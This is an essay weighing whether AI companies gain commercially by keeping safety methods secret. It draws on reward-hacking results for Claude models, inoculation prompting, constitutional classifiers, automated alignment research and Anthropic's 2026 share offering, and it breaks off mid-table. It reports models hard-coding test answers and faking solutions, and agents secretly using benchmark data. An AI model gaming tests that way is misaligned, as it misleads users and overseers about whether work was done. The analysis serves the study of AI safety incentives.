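# Proprietary safety methods as a commercial advantage among competing AI companies

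## The argument for keeping safety methods secret

Companies that train large AI models also develop techniques to make those models dependable and hard to misuse. A safety technique is proprietary when a company keeps its working details from competitors. This secrecy can be profitable because customers may choose the more dependable product. It also leaves everyone else at greater risk, because the same technique would make rival models less likely to cause accidents or help someone do harm. People who follow the industry disagree about how strong the commercial motive is and how much it influences what companies publish.

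Suppose a company sells a model that writes software, and a customer asks it for a function that must pass a set of tests. When the model cannot solve the problem, it sometimes writes code that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected answers, so the function passes the tests but does not work on other inputs. The company's researchers then find a change in training that mostly stops this. If the company keeps the change secret instead of publishing it for competitors to use on their own models, it can offer a coding model that fakes its results less often than theirs, at least for a while.

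Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, was close to this position in 2025. Researchers call the fault reward hacking, in which a model trained to hit a measurable target learns to hit it without doing the task. In its system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 (2025), the testing report released with the two models, Anthropic acknowledged that the earlier Claude Sonnet 3.7 tended to hard-code answers. On average, Opus 4 did so 67% less often and Sonnet 4 did so 69% less often. On a set of coding problems that Anthropic's staff chose because Sonnet 3.7 tended to game them, an automated grader caught Sonnet 3.7 cheating 44% of the time and Sonnet 4 cheating 4% of the time.

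The card gives much less detail on how the staff achieved this. They monitored training more closely, made the training environments harder to exploit, adjusted the reward, and reworded the instructions in those environments to better match what the reward measured. A competitor can learn from this where to look but would still have to work out what to do. Anthropic published in full its evidence that the method works, but only outlined the details a rival would need to reproduce it.

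Five months later, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), including Anthropic staff, published a full method for countering the same fault. *Inoculation Prompting* proposed asking for the bad behaviour during training. The researchers trained Alibaba's Qwen-2-7B on programming answers that all hard-coded the test case. They added an instruction to each training prompt to write code that works only on the provided test, then left it out when they used the trained model. This model cheated less and solved more problems than one trained on the same answers without the instruction. They argue that the instruction already accounts for the cheating, so the model does not learn it as a habit. They released their code publicly. The method looks much like Anthropic's remark about rewording its training instructions, but this does not prove that one led to the other.

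Within six months, one company kept most of a method secret, and some of its staff helped make public another method for fixing the same fault. An explanation of commercial secrecy has to account for both.

### What a safety method is, and who competes

A safety method is a technique for making an AI system reliable, aligned with the intentions of its developer and users, or resistant to misuse, or for testing whether it has these qualities. Alignment training alters the model itself, as the changes to Claude's rewards did, while a misuse classifier is a separate program that screens a model's inputs or outputs. Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 describes classifiers that detect when someone is using Fable 5 for cybersecurity work and pass the request to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8.

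Evaluations test a model's behaviour. For Claude 4, Anthropic's staff wrote coding tasks that were impossible because of a planted bug or a missing component, and counted how often the model faked a solution. Monitoring means watching a system as it trains or works. In the same project, this took both automated classifiers and human reviewers who had learned to spot reward hacks. Interpretability research studies the computation inside the model. In one small example, *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026), a later extension of the Wichers technique, measured how far 1,040 typed instructions could push a model's internal state towards the state that a special training label produces, and found that none reached it.

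In late 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are close rivals in the most capable models. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists Meta, Microsoft and Amazon alongside them as members of the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit through which the industry works on safety. Elon Musk's SpaceXAI also competes, as do Chinese developers such as Alibaba and DeepSeek, which release many of their models with open weights that anyone can download, run and modify. The Chinese developers can also read anything an American company publishes for the benefit of its American rivals.

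### Four premises

The argument for secrecy borrows an idea from international relations, which distinguishes what a party gains in itself (an absolute gain) from what it gains compared with a rival (a relative gain). A government may reject a treaty that would make it richer if the treaty would make a hostile neighbour richer still, because the neighbour could use the extra wealth against it. The stakes are lower between companies, where a company loses sales if a competitor's coding model is equally trustworthy and wins some customers who would otherwise have stayed.

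Written out, the argument has four premises.

1. Customers reward safer products, by buying more of them or by paying more for them.
2. The company can keep the method from its rivals.
3. If rivals adopt the method, the company loses more in sales than it gains from their greater safety.
4. Publishing brings too little in return to make up the difference.

Therefore the company withholds the method, which some critics call safety hoarding. A company may also stay silent because papers take time to write or because some details would help attackers, but the commercial argument depends on every one of its premises.

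Anthropic evidently thought customers would reward safety. In its launch announcement, *Introducing Claude 4*, the company told buyers that both models were 65% less likely than Sonnet 3.7 to use shortcuts or loopholes on tasks that invite them. Anthropic's Alex Albert told SiliconANGLE (2025) that the company had cut reward hacking by about 80%. These claims are evidence of how Anthropic marketed the models. They don't show that anyone switched supplier as a result, and Anthropic kept its prices level with those of earlier Opus and Sonnet models, so any reward had to come through extra use. Better evidence would be customers who switched to a model, or paid more for it, when it became safer but otherwise stayed the same. The Claude 4 release cannot provide that evidence because the models also became better at programming.

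Buyers also have trouble seeing what they are paying for. Figures of 65%, 67 to 69% and 80% all describe roughly the same improvement, and customers have no way to choose among them. Anthropic itself first reported in the system card that Opus 4's rate of cheating on the impossible tasks was 5% when the prompt warned against it, and later corrected the figure to 19%.

Customers' willingness to pay for safety is also limited by how much of the harm falls on them. A faked test harms the buyer directly, but a slightly higher chance of a catastrophe affects everybody, and the buyer bears only a small share of that risk, much as a factory's customers bear only a small share of the harm from its smoke. A buyer would therefore probably pay to prevent faked tests but pay very little to reduce the risk of a catastrophe.

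**Can the company keep the method to itself?** Economists call knowledge excludable when its holder can in practice prevent others from using it. When the holder can't, others may benefit from research they did not pay for, which is called a spillover. Evidence of whether a safety method is excludable includes how long rivals take to develop it on their own and how much they can learn from the product, published results, or people who change jobs.

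The published record on reward hacking points both ways. A second paper on the same technique, also called *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), came out in the same month. Had two groups found the idea separately, secrecy would have bought either of them very little time, but the shared name suggests that they knew of each other's work. On the other side, the details turn out to matter a lot. In an experiment on flattery, where the model had learned to agree with users' wrong answers, Wichers and colleagues found that changing "Behave as if the above solution is correct" to "Respond as if" lost much of the effect. A rival with the idea and the wrong wording might have concluded that the method does not work. (Their paper also supplies a way round this: the instructions that most strongly produce the bad behaviour before training tend to work best during it.)

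A company can even publish part of a safety method and keep its advantage. Anthropic published the exact wording of a warning that made its new models cheat less on impossible tasks. The warning cut Sonnet 4's cheating rate from 51% to 7%, but it didn't help Sonnet 3.7, which cheated 78% of the time without it and 80% with it. Competitors could copy the warning, but Anthropic kept private the training that made its new models follow it.

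Reward hacking remains a problem, so a method that fixed it would still be valuable. Anthropic's safety assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 still covered it. *Reward Hacking*, an outside summary of the company's April 2026 system card, gives hacking rates on impossible coding problems of 45% for Opus 4.6 and 37.5% for the newer Claude Mythos Preview. Another approach, training a model to follow a set character, did not help in the experiments in *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), where OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-20b still hacked after training in environments that rewarded hacks.

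The hardest premise to test is that the sales a company would lose by sharing a safety method outweigh the benefit of safer rivals, because both amounts depend on what would happen if it shared the method. To estimate the lost sales, one would need to know how many customers chose the company for its safety and would leave once a competitor matched it. The benefit depends on the chance that the method would prevent a serious accident at a rival, and on how much of the damage from that accident would have reached the company. Nobody outside the companies has these numbers.

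Still, the answer probably differs from method to method. When a rival's model fakes a test, the rival's customers suffer and the company that has the fix loses nothing, so the premise looks sound. It looks weaker for a method that stops a model from helping someone build a weapon, because a failure at any company could hurt the whole industry and, by the reasoning above, few customers would change supplier over it. If this is right, the commercial reason for secrecy is strongest for methods that buyers benefit from every day and weakest for those that guard against disaster.

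The division is not strict, though. The second *Inoculation Prompting* paper studied models that learn to behave maliciously in general from examples of insecure code. It reports that the technique kept this behaviour from appearing by default, although a prompt as simple as "You are evil" could bring it back. The same technique can thus improve a product and address a graver danger, so a company that hides it for commercial advantage also hides its use against that danger.

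**Does publishing bring enough in return?** Publishing is usually said to improve a company's reputation, make recruitment easier and bring help from outsiders. Inoculation prompting is an example of the last. Wichers and colleagues had tested it only on supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers, and left reinforcement learning, in which it learns by trial and reward, to later work. *Countdown-Code* (2026) compared several remedies during reinforcement learning and found that all of them pushed cheating below 20%, but that inoculation prompting set back the model's performance on the real task, which then only partly recovered. Penalizing the model for each hack it was caught in, or removing the cheating examples beforehand, preserved that performance better. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) applied the same intuition in a different form. *Neologism Inoculation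 Prompting* extended the method with special labels, and two of three models hard-coded tests far less often than after another inoculation method, though the extension failed on flattery and on abusive replies.

A company that had kept the technique secret would have had to discover its drawback alone. Such outside criticism is worth money, but competitors can read it too, so the publisher gains in absolute terms but may gain nothing relative to them. Settling the premise would require knowing whether the original company uses these corrections better or faster than its rivals do.

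### The case for sharing

The opposing position is that competitors should share safety knowledge more readily than anything else, because an accident at one company can hurt the others. If one company's model does serious harm, legislators are unlikely to restrict that company alone, and frightened customers may not distinguish carefully between suppliers. In the worst cases, the harm reaches competitors' staff and owners along with everyone else. A safety method is also easy to share once it exists, because one developer's use of it doesn't limit another's. Companies that share their methods can still compete on speed, price and ability.

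Felstead argues that exchanging alignment methods and evaluation measures would let effective techniques spread quickly and spare companies from repeating each other's work. He writes that this "raises the safety floor across the industry". He expects coordination to reduce risk more than piecemeal improvements at individual companies would, and to give each company a stake in the others' standards. He does not expect it to make their products alike.

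Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, announced in September 2026 that his company was working on safety with Google DeepMind and Anthropic. According to TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety*, he compared the arrangement to aviation, where competitors have worked together on safety for decades. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI collaborating with Google and Anthropic to address AI safety* traces the talks to July, when Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a standards body for the industry. This is a departure for companies that compete so hard. However, neither account mentions the companies sharing their training methods, and they can agree on standards and tests while keeping those methods secret.

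Supporters of secrecy accept that a rival's accident would hurt a company that withheld its safety methods, but they claim that sharing those methods would hurt it more through lost sales. Defenders of sharing answer that lost sales are easier to count than the harm from an accident, so a company comparing the two will tend to underestimate the accident. I have found no measurement that would settle the disagreement.

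They also need to say which kind of sharing they mean. If the danger from a rival's accident outweighs the lost sales, a company should publish even if no competitor does the same. If the danger is smaller, publishing makes sense only in exchange for competitors' methods, and each company is then tempted to take those methods while keeping its own secret. Felstead quotes Amanda Askell and colleagues, who in 2019 described the race to the bottom on safety as this kind of problem, in which each expects to gain by defecting even though everyone would be better off cooperating.

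Both positions also assume that rivals would use a published method. If rivals ignore it, the company that published it loses no customers to them and is no safer from their accidents. *Countdown-Code* found that inoculation prompting somewhat reduced performance on the real task, which is a reason to think that some rivals would ignore a published method.

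## Which safety methods can give a company an edge

A company gains little by keeping a safety method secret if customers don't notice its effects, if rivals can easily figure it out, or if it makes the model perform worse.

Whether a safety method gives a company an edge depends partly on who bears the failure it prevents. Buyers have more reason to pay for protection from faked tests than from disasters that mostly harm other people. A company may still want to prevent those disasters, out of conscience or fear of regulators.

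A method's commercial value also depends on whether rivals can work it out. They can learn a lot by buying access to a competitor's model and studying its answers. They can also train their own model on those answers (distillation), which copies the behaviour without revealing how the competitor produced it. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents search for safety training methods. They forbade the agents to distil from a stronger model, because an improvement copied that way would not have shown that the agents' own methods worked. Rivals can also learn from people. An engineer who changes employer may leave the training data behind but still remembers which approaches failed, which can save the new employer a lot of work.

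The last test is whether the method makes the model more capable. If it does, the company would want it even if nobody cared about safety, and would probably guard it like any other engineering advance. Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) point out in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* that no clear boundary separates safety research from capability research, and that publishing work that serves both could put a company at a commercial disadvantage.

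The table applies the three tests to six kinds of method. The entries are judgements about the typical case, and individual methods will differ.

| Kind of method | Who bears the failure | Can rivals work it out? | Does it add capability? | Likely edge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-hacking fixes | Mostly the buyer | They can measure the result, but can't easily infer the training | Often | Strong |
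| Misuse classifiers | Mostly third parties | They can see what gets blocked, but not the training data | No | Small, mainly through lower costs |
| Scalable oversight | Buyers now, everyone later | Hardly from the product, more easily from former staff | Yes, if it works | Potentially strong |
| Interpretability | Nobody directly | Hardly from the product | Indirectly | Uncertain and delayed |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | Mostly third parties | Hardly from the product | Rarely | Small |
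| Written behaviour specifications | Buyers in daily use, third parties in extreme cases | They can infer much of the text, but not the training | A little | Small for the text, larger for the training |

The argument for secrecy is strongest for reward-hacking fixes, because a model that solves problems instead of faking solutions is a better product. The main threat to this advantage is that someone else finds another fix, as happened with inoculation prompting.

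Buyers gain almost nothing from a misuse classifier that stops other customers from making weapons. But they notice when it blocks them by mistake, and a chemist who is refused an answer to an ordinary question may try a competitor. A company therefore gains an edge by screening cheaply and with few mistakes. Secrecy about classifiers is poor evidence of a commercial motive, since a company may be hiding the details from attackers.

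Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI work that people can't reliably judge, such as a program too long for anyone to read. In their survey, Delaney and colleagues describe several approaches. One model can grade another against written principles. In debate, two copies of a model argue opposite sides while a person decides who is right. A person can also work with many copies of a model, and the developer then trains the next model to imitate what the team produces. Supervision that catches more mistakes also trains a model better, so a method that worked would improve the product as well as its safety. However, Delaney and colleagues expected companies to favour techniques they could use soon over speculative ones such as debate.

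Interpretability research rarely produces anything a customer could buy. Delaney and colleagues thought it would impress technical recruits more than customers, and that a better understanding of models might eventually help companies design better ones. It has since contributed to Anthropic's newer misuse classifiers, which rely on probes, small programs that read a model's internal state. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* traces these probes to the company's interpretability work. A company deciding what to publish can't easily foresee uses like this.

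A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model could, for example, help someone design a biological weapon. Its value depends on regulators and the public believing the result, and a secret test convinces few of them. But to find out what a model can do at its best, evaluators often have to train it further or give it tools, and Delaney and colleagues note that this may teach them how to make models more capable in general. A company could therefore have reason to publish the test but keep secret how it prepared the model.

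A behaviour specification sets out how a model should act, including what it should refuse and whose instructions take priority. Rivals could reconstruct much of it by questioning the model, and some companies publish theirs anyway. Getting a model to follow the specification is the harder part. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic published in 2022, a model judges outputs against a fixed list of principles written by people, and those judgements guide its training. Two companies could use the same list and still produce models that behave differently.

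### How human feedback became a product

The best-known method to move from safety research into a product is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People choose the better of two answers, and a reward model learns to predict their choices. The developer then trains the main model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. In the usual version, if answers A and B receive scores r(A) and r(B), the predicted chance that a person prefers A is 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))). Equal scores give A a 50% chance, and a one-point lead gives it a 73% chance.

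The method began as an answer to a safety problem. People find it hard to write down everything they want from an AI system but much easier to recognise a good result, so the system can learn from their judgements. The researcher Paul Christiano wrote about the idea in 2015 and developed it at OpenAI from 2017, the year he and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published it. OpenAI published its first results with language models in 2019, a refined version in 2020, and a version for following users' instructions in 2022. ChatGPT, which OpenAI trained this way, came out that November and reached an estimated 100 million monthly users within two months.

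RLHF easily passes two of the three tests, since buyers benefit directly and the model becomes more useful. OpenAI published the method instead of keeping it from rivals, but turning a published method into a product still takes skill. One critic of the research claimed in 2023 that Anthropic was the only other company focused on capabilities to have set up its own RLHF system before ChatGPT, and that many of its staff had come from OpenAI. The first claim is probably too strong, given DeepMind's part in the 2017 paper. But people clearly did take know-how with them when they changed companies. Geoffrey Irving, who started OpenAI's larger effort on language models, went to DeepMind, and Jan Leike, who took over the team in 2021, later went to Anthropic.

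Christiano (2023), in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, defended research on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) against the criticism that it had done more harm than good by making AI more profitable. He argued that researchers needed a working basic method before they could study its failures, and that more ambitious proposals such as debate would reuse much of the same machinery. He also thought the research had little commercial effect, because companies could get nearly the same results by training models to imitate good answers and would have adopted RLHF eventually whatever safety researchers did.

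The critic replied that RLHF was almost the only difference between ChatGPT and the earlier GPT-3, and estimated that ChatGPT had led to roughly $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities. Christiano thought the chat format, easy access and the public's surprise at progress it had missed mattered more than RLHF. The critic put total AI investment in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, which made the extra money 2% to 5% of the total. Christiano found that plausible and guessed that such an increase might bring advanced AI forward by a week or two. The critic still thought this money would speed up AI more than most investment would.

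The available comparisons don't settle how much RLHF itself contributed. In 2022, OpenAI released two similar models, one trained on examples and the other with RLHF, and Christiano considered the difference modest. But the examples were outputs that human reviewers had rated highly, so the first model had learned from human feedback too, and the two may also have started from different data. The critic instead cited Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which threatened users in early 2023, as an example of what a company gets without RLHF, but this relied on an outsider's guess about how Microsoft had trained it.

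If imitation was nearly as good, OpenAI lost little by publishing, because rivals already had a substitute. But if the critic was right, OpenAI gave them something very valuable.

### The alignment tax

The alignment tax is the performance, money or time that a developer gives up to make a model safer. If a model is worth V to its developer without a safety method and W with it, after all costs, the tax is (V − W) / V. The tax is negative when the safer model is worth more, as with RLHF, where people found the trained model much more helpful. The tax was positive for inoculation prompting in the *Countdown-Code* experiments, where the model cheated less but did worse at the real task.

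Rivals will want to copy a safety method that also improves a model's performance or makes it cheaper to build or run, so publishing the method can reduce sales for the company that developed it. Rivals may ignore a method that worsens performance or raises costs unless their customers or regulators demand it.

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers show that a safety method's overhead can be large at first and fall quickly. These classifiers screen for attempts to get Claude's help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, reported that the first version added 23.7% to the computing cost of running the model and raised the share of queries Claude refused by 0.38 percentage points. For a company spending $100 million a year to run its models, that would mean another $23.7 million a year, plus about 3,800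 extra refusals per million queries.

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) first replaced a classifier that read only the user's input with one that read the whole exchange, which raised the computation needed for screening to 150% of the earlier system's. Then they had a smaller classifier check every conversation and pass only the suspicious ones to a larger one, which cut the computation to 27.8% of the earlier system's. In the final version, a probe does the first check by reading calculations Claude has already made and sends about 5.5% of traffic to the larger classifier, which cut the figure to 3.5%. The paper illustrates the saving with Google's Gemma models, where a probe needs about 377,000 calculations for each piece of text, compared with about 8 billion for even a small separate classifier.

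Anthropic puts the final cost at about 1% of the cost of running Claude Opus 4.0. The percentage would probably be higher for a cheaper model, because the larger classifier costs the same to run whichever model it protects.

The improvement in refusals is harder to judge. Anthropic reports that they fell by 87%, from 0.38% to 0.05%. But when Cunningham and colleagues compared the systems, the earlier one refused only 0.073% of queries, so the fall was closer to a third. Their two intermediate systems refused slightly less than the final one, at 0.038% and 0.036%, and the final one improved on them mainly in cost.

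Even the cheaper system has a positive tax, because it adds some cost and most customers get nothing from it. If Anthropic had kept the saving secret, it could have run its models for about 18% less than an otherwise identical rival using the first version, but it would have had no such advantage over a rival that used no classifiers. Publishing the cheaper design makes such a rival more likely to adopt classifiers, since a company unwilling to raise its running costs by 24% for screening might accept a 1% increase.

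### What companies had reason to study in 2024

Delaney and colleagues at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, asked which kinds of safety research a company had a reason to do. They collected 80 papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024, and sorted them into nine approaches. Human feedback accounted for 31 papers, interpretability for 19, robustness for 10 and safety evaluations for nine. The other five approaches accounted for the remaining 11. They also listed two more approaches on which they found no papers: safety when several AI systems interact, and control, which means preventing a model from doing harm even if its goals differ from its developer's.

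The survey covered three incentives for a company to research each approach: the work could improve its reputation with customers and recruits, help it comply with regulation, or make its models more useful. It left out the values of founders and staff because it was unclear how these would affect the choice of research.

Human feedback did well on all three, at least in the forms companies could already use. RLHF made chatbots less offensive, less likely to give illegal advice and, above all, more helpful. Robustness, meaning reliable behaviour in unusual situations and under attack, would let companies sell models for high-stakes work such as surgery or driving. Evaluations would help mainly with reputation and regulation, although companies had a reason to make their own tests too easy. According to the survey, companies would probably have little commercial interest in building deliberately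 misaligned models for study, in the safety of interacting systems, or in new kinds of AI that would be safe by design.

Delaney and colleagues considered honesty research extremely valuable commercially, because customers want models that don't make things up, but they found only three papers on it in their survey. The count of published papers doesn't show whether companies had done little honesty research or had kept their best work private. The researchers expected more work on honesty but warned that companies might not publish it.

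The 2024 survey mentioned a model that tampered with its own reward only as a laboratory example of power-seeking, but by May 2025 Anthropic was using lower rates of reward hacking to sell Claude. The survey also predicted that companies would withhold much of their robustness research for fear of helping attackers, yet Anthropic has published two detailed papers on its classifiers. Researchers including Anthropic staff have deliberately trained models to cheat so they could test inoculation prompting, which fits the survey's suggestion that Anthropic might continue such work against its commercial incentives.

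The largest change is in who does the research. Delaney and colleagues expected AI to help with more safety work over time, but thought full automation was still far off in most fields.

### When AI models find the methods

Two years later, Chen and colleagues had agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 work on ten alignment failures, including reward hacking, flattery, deception and revealing private information. Five agents worked in parallel on each failure for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a survey of earlier research, chose a method and described it in a short paper before seeing any results. It then used the method to train a small open-weight model for about 30 minutes on one specialised chip. A separate program scored the model, and the agents could build on one another's work.

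The score for each benchmark, or standard test, was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

(score − starting score) / (perfect score − starting score)

A model whose score rose from 0.4 to 0.7 would have closed half the gap to a perfect score of 1. For each failure, the researchers combined three to five benchmarks with a geometric mean and gave a method zero overall if even one didn't improve, so an agent couldn't succeed by doing well on a single benchmark. They also rejected methods that clearly reduced the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions, which in effect limited the alignment tax.

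For all ten failures, the agents' top method also improved the model's score on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods the researchers chose to test further kept working on models up to 4.7 times as large. The researchers also asked 28 people with AI safety experience to spend up to eight hours each developing a method. They submitted ideas for seven of the failures, and the best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison favours the agents, because the people could not revise their ideas after seeing results and the agents' score is the best of about 150 attempts. Even so, starting the agents from human ideas did not improve their results.

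If agents can find safety methods this well, rivals may not need to learn a company's secret. Each agent cost about $4 an hour in model fees, compared with $150 for a human researcher. Five agents working for the full 48 hours would cost about $960, not counting the chips. Many universities could afford that, and the researchers released their code and benchmarks. A secret method might give a company only a short lead on a failure that public benchmarks measure well. This weakens the case for hiding even reward-hacking fixes, though the agents found theirs on a model far smaller than the ones companies sell.

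Computing power matters more for full-size models. Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 try to improve the alignment of an early version of the stronger Opus 4.8, which had not yet had most of its normal alignment training. Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions in 60 hours. The best used about 2,400 training examples and brought the model close to the released version's alignment scores. Outsiders could not have done this, because they had neither the early model nor Anthropic's means of training it. Chen and colleagues caution that they measured only the ten failures, so the result does not show that the model was as well aligned overall as the released version.

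So the advantage moves partly to computing power, but good measurements also become more valuable. The agents need a score to optimize, and when they worked with only one benchmark, their gains did not carry over to others. A company with better private tests could have its agents fix problems that competitors have not learned to measure, which would give it a commercial reason to keep those tests secret. It would also need to watch its agents for cheating, which Chen and colleagues found in 2.4% of 1,601 runs, including secretly using benchmark data and resubmitting the same method in the hope of a luckier score.

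Progress on some safety problems can't be scored reliably. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that alignment research includes many tasks whose results are hard to check, so automated research could look convincing while containing errors that neither people nor AI agents notice. Some scalable oversight problems are hard to check in this way, but others can be scored. In an experiment Anthropic reported in April 2026, the task was to train a strong model using a weaker one as its teacher. The score was how much of the gap they closed between the teacher's performance and what the strong model could achieve with correct answers. Two researchers closed 23% of the gap in seven days. Claude agents closed 97% after five more days, at a cost of about $18,000. The agents could do this because the researchers already knew the correct answers and could score every attempt.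 Where nobody knows the correct answers, a company still needs people who can tell good research from bad, and it can't replace them with more computing power.

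## Whether customers pay for safer AI

A safety method can work well and be hard to copy, yet earn its owner nothing if nobody pays for what it does. Safety could bring in money in three ways. Some buyers prefer a dependable product and will pay more for it or use it more. Others are regulated and need proof that a system meets the rules. A company that can make a new model safe quickly can also start selling it sooner, which brings in money even if customers never think about safety.

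### What Anthropic told investors

*Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026) describes a draft of Anthropic's prospectus, the document a company must file before it can sell shares to the American public. Reuters saw the draft in September 2026, before Anthropic filed the public version, or S-1, on 26 October (Anthropic, 2026). In the draft, Anthropic called reliable and secure AI a collective responsibility and said it believed "that the market will reward it". But it described the returns on its safety spending as unclear and did not disclose the amount. It had said earlier that safety work took about 6% of the computing power it used for research in a sample week in July.

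According to Yeni Safak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*, Anthropic conceded in its public filing that its safeguards might make its models improve more slowly than those of rivals that accept no such limits. Even if buyers pay something for safety, they may pay more for capability, so a company that makes its models safer but less capable could lose sales overall.

Neither statement is a measurement. A prospectus is partly meant to sell shares, and its list of risks protects the company if investors later complain that they weren't warned. Anthropic's list fills 93 of the filing's 335 pages, but Jay Ritter, who studies public offerings at the University of Florida, says in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that long lists are common.

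According to newmoney's *Οι 240.000 λέξεις της Anthropic που τρομάζουν τους επενδυτές*, a Greek account of Anthropic's filing, the founders present their devotion to the company's mission as a competitive advantage. They give two reasons, neither of which involves customers: it attracts talented staff, and it keeps the company on the work that matters most to humanity. Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviewed the filing in his newsletter thezvi, thinks Anthropic understated how much it would give up for safety, to sound like a normal company. If he is right, Anthropic did not expect investors to believe that safety pays for itself.

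He also concludes that Anthropic will slow its most advanced work only if the whole industry does. That would make little sense if customers paid enough for caution, because Anthropic could then slow down alone and profit from it. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reports a stronger pledge from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, when the shares began trading on 19 November. He said the company would take as long as necessary over training and releasing models, whatever the business pressure, a promise that matters most when safety costs money.

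The success of Anthropic's share sale doesn't settle whether customers pay for safer AI. The company raised a record $81.3 billion at $83 a share (The Tech Portal, *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since*, 2026), and the shares closed their first day at just over $97 (Stan, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, 2026). But investors were buying a share in all of Anthropic's growth, and the price doesn't measure how much of that growth they expected safety to bring.

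Anthropic's spending on safety doesn't prove that customers will pay for it, because the seven co-founders control 50.1% of the vote and can fund safety even if customers won't. *Anthropic's IPO pitch embraces AI's promise and peril*, in The Straits Times, reports a warning in the September draft that the co-founders' decisions may conflict with the company's financial interests.

### Buyers who want a dependable product

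Amodei has argued that safety and sales go together. In December 2025, he told Fortune that businesses want models they can easily control and understand, and that the world needs them to avoid disaster, according to Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025).

The way Anthropic finds customers gives some support to the idea that customers pay for safety improvements they can notice. The New Republic's *Anthropic's Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* includes passages in which the company describes people who use Claude on their own and then press for it at work. These people notice everyday faults such as a faked test or an invented reference, so fixing such faults can help win a whole organisation as a customer, but they can't notice that a model has become less likely to help someone build a weapon.

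Large customers could also act quickly on a preference for safety. Many of Anthropic's largest customers have no long-term contracts and can cut back or leave, according to the Swedish business site Dagens PS. Five customers supplied 25% of its revenue, or about $8.3 billion of $33.24 billion, in the first nine months of 2026, newmoney reports. If one of them made safety a condition of staying, Anthropic would have a strong commercial reason to meet it.

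On Vercel, a platform where software developers can choose among many AI models, open models processed more than half of the text traffic in August 2026, up from 13% in April, while Anthropic received nearly two-thirds of the money spent, Yeni Safak reports. If both figures cover the same traffic, Anthropic had about 65% of the spending and less than half of the text, so its customers paid at least 1.8 times as much for a given amount of text as everyone else did on average.

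Many developers pay a premium for Claude. They may do so because it is dependable, because it programs well, or because they already know it, and the figures don't show which. Lower prices seem a likelier reason for the growth of open models. Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, sells its Kimi K3.1 Pro for half the price of Claude Opus 5.5.

The security incidents of 2026 gave customers a reason to reconsider their suppliers. In July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had breached three organisations during cybersecurity tests, according to Anadolu Agency. Wang and Soni mention a report that an OpenAI model breached Australia's health-system database. Yet Anthropic's revenue from July to September was $16.96 billion, 47% more than in the previous quarter.

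Growth had been much faster in that previous quarter, at 145%. Mowshowitz attributes the slowdown mainly to model quality, saying that users disliked several recent versions of Claude and were impressed by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. He also mentions problems with data retention on Claude Fable, but not the security incidents. This is one commentator's judgement, and sales might have grown faster without the incidents. Customers worried by the incidents also had no obvious alternative, since Anthropic's main rival had incidents too.

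### Buyers who need proof

A bank that uses a model to assess loans may have to show a regulator that the model does what its supplier claims. Suppose the rules allow at most one wrong decision in 100. A supplier whose model errs once in 90 decisions can't sell to the bank, but suppliers whose models err once in 110 or once in 1,000 can. A supplier therefore has a commercial reason to meet the standard but not to go far beyond it, unless the bank also cares about the errors themselves.

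Governments can create demand for safer AI. Matheny told the science committee of the US House of Representatives that official standards and testing had made American aircraft, cars and medicines safer, which won consumers' trust and helped those industries lead their markets. He thought the same could happen with AI. This is an argument for tests that every supplier takes, since buyers can't compare suppliers that each use their own secret test.

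Governments can also penalise a supplier for its safeguards. Anthropic refused to let the US Department of War use its models for every lawful purpose, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026, President Trump said he had directed all federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, and the department later designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that a district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but a divided appeals panel upheld the designation in September. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case.

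Anthropic warned investors that the dispute could make other customers delay or abandon purchases, or demand extra protection in their contracts. The two sides disagreed about permitted uses, not how well a safety method worked, but a very large buyer still treated limits that protect other people as a fault in the product.

### Selling a new model sooner

A company that finds a dangerous fault late in development must delay the model or sell it with the fault. If a safety method removes the fault in one week instead of four, the company can start selling three weeks earlier.

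In the September draft, Anthropic told investors that new models drive customers' usage and therefore its revenue. It called a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases inherent to staying at the frontier, Wang and Soni report. More than 80% of the last quarter's revenue came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Safak, citing the public filing.

These figures allow a rough estimate of what a month's delay might cost. Revenue of $16.96 billion in the third quarter is about $5.65 billion a month. If 80% of it came from recent models, they brought in about $4.52 billion a month. The loss depends on how much of that money customers would spend elsewhere, or not spend at all, during the delay. The table assumes that the 80% applies to the third quarter, that all the recent models arrive a month late, and that customers return after the month.

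| Share of recent-model revenue lost during the delay | Cost of one month |
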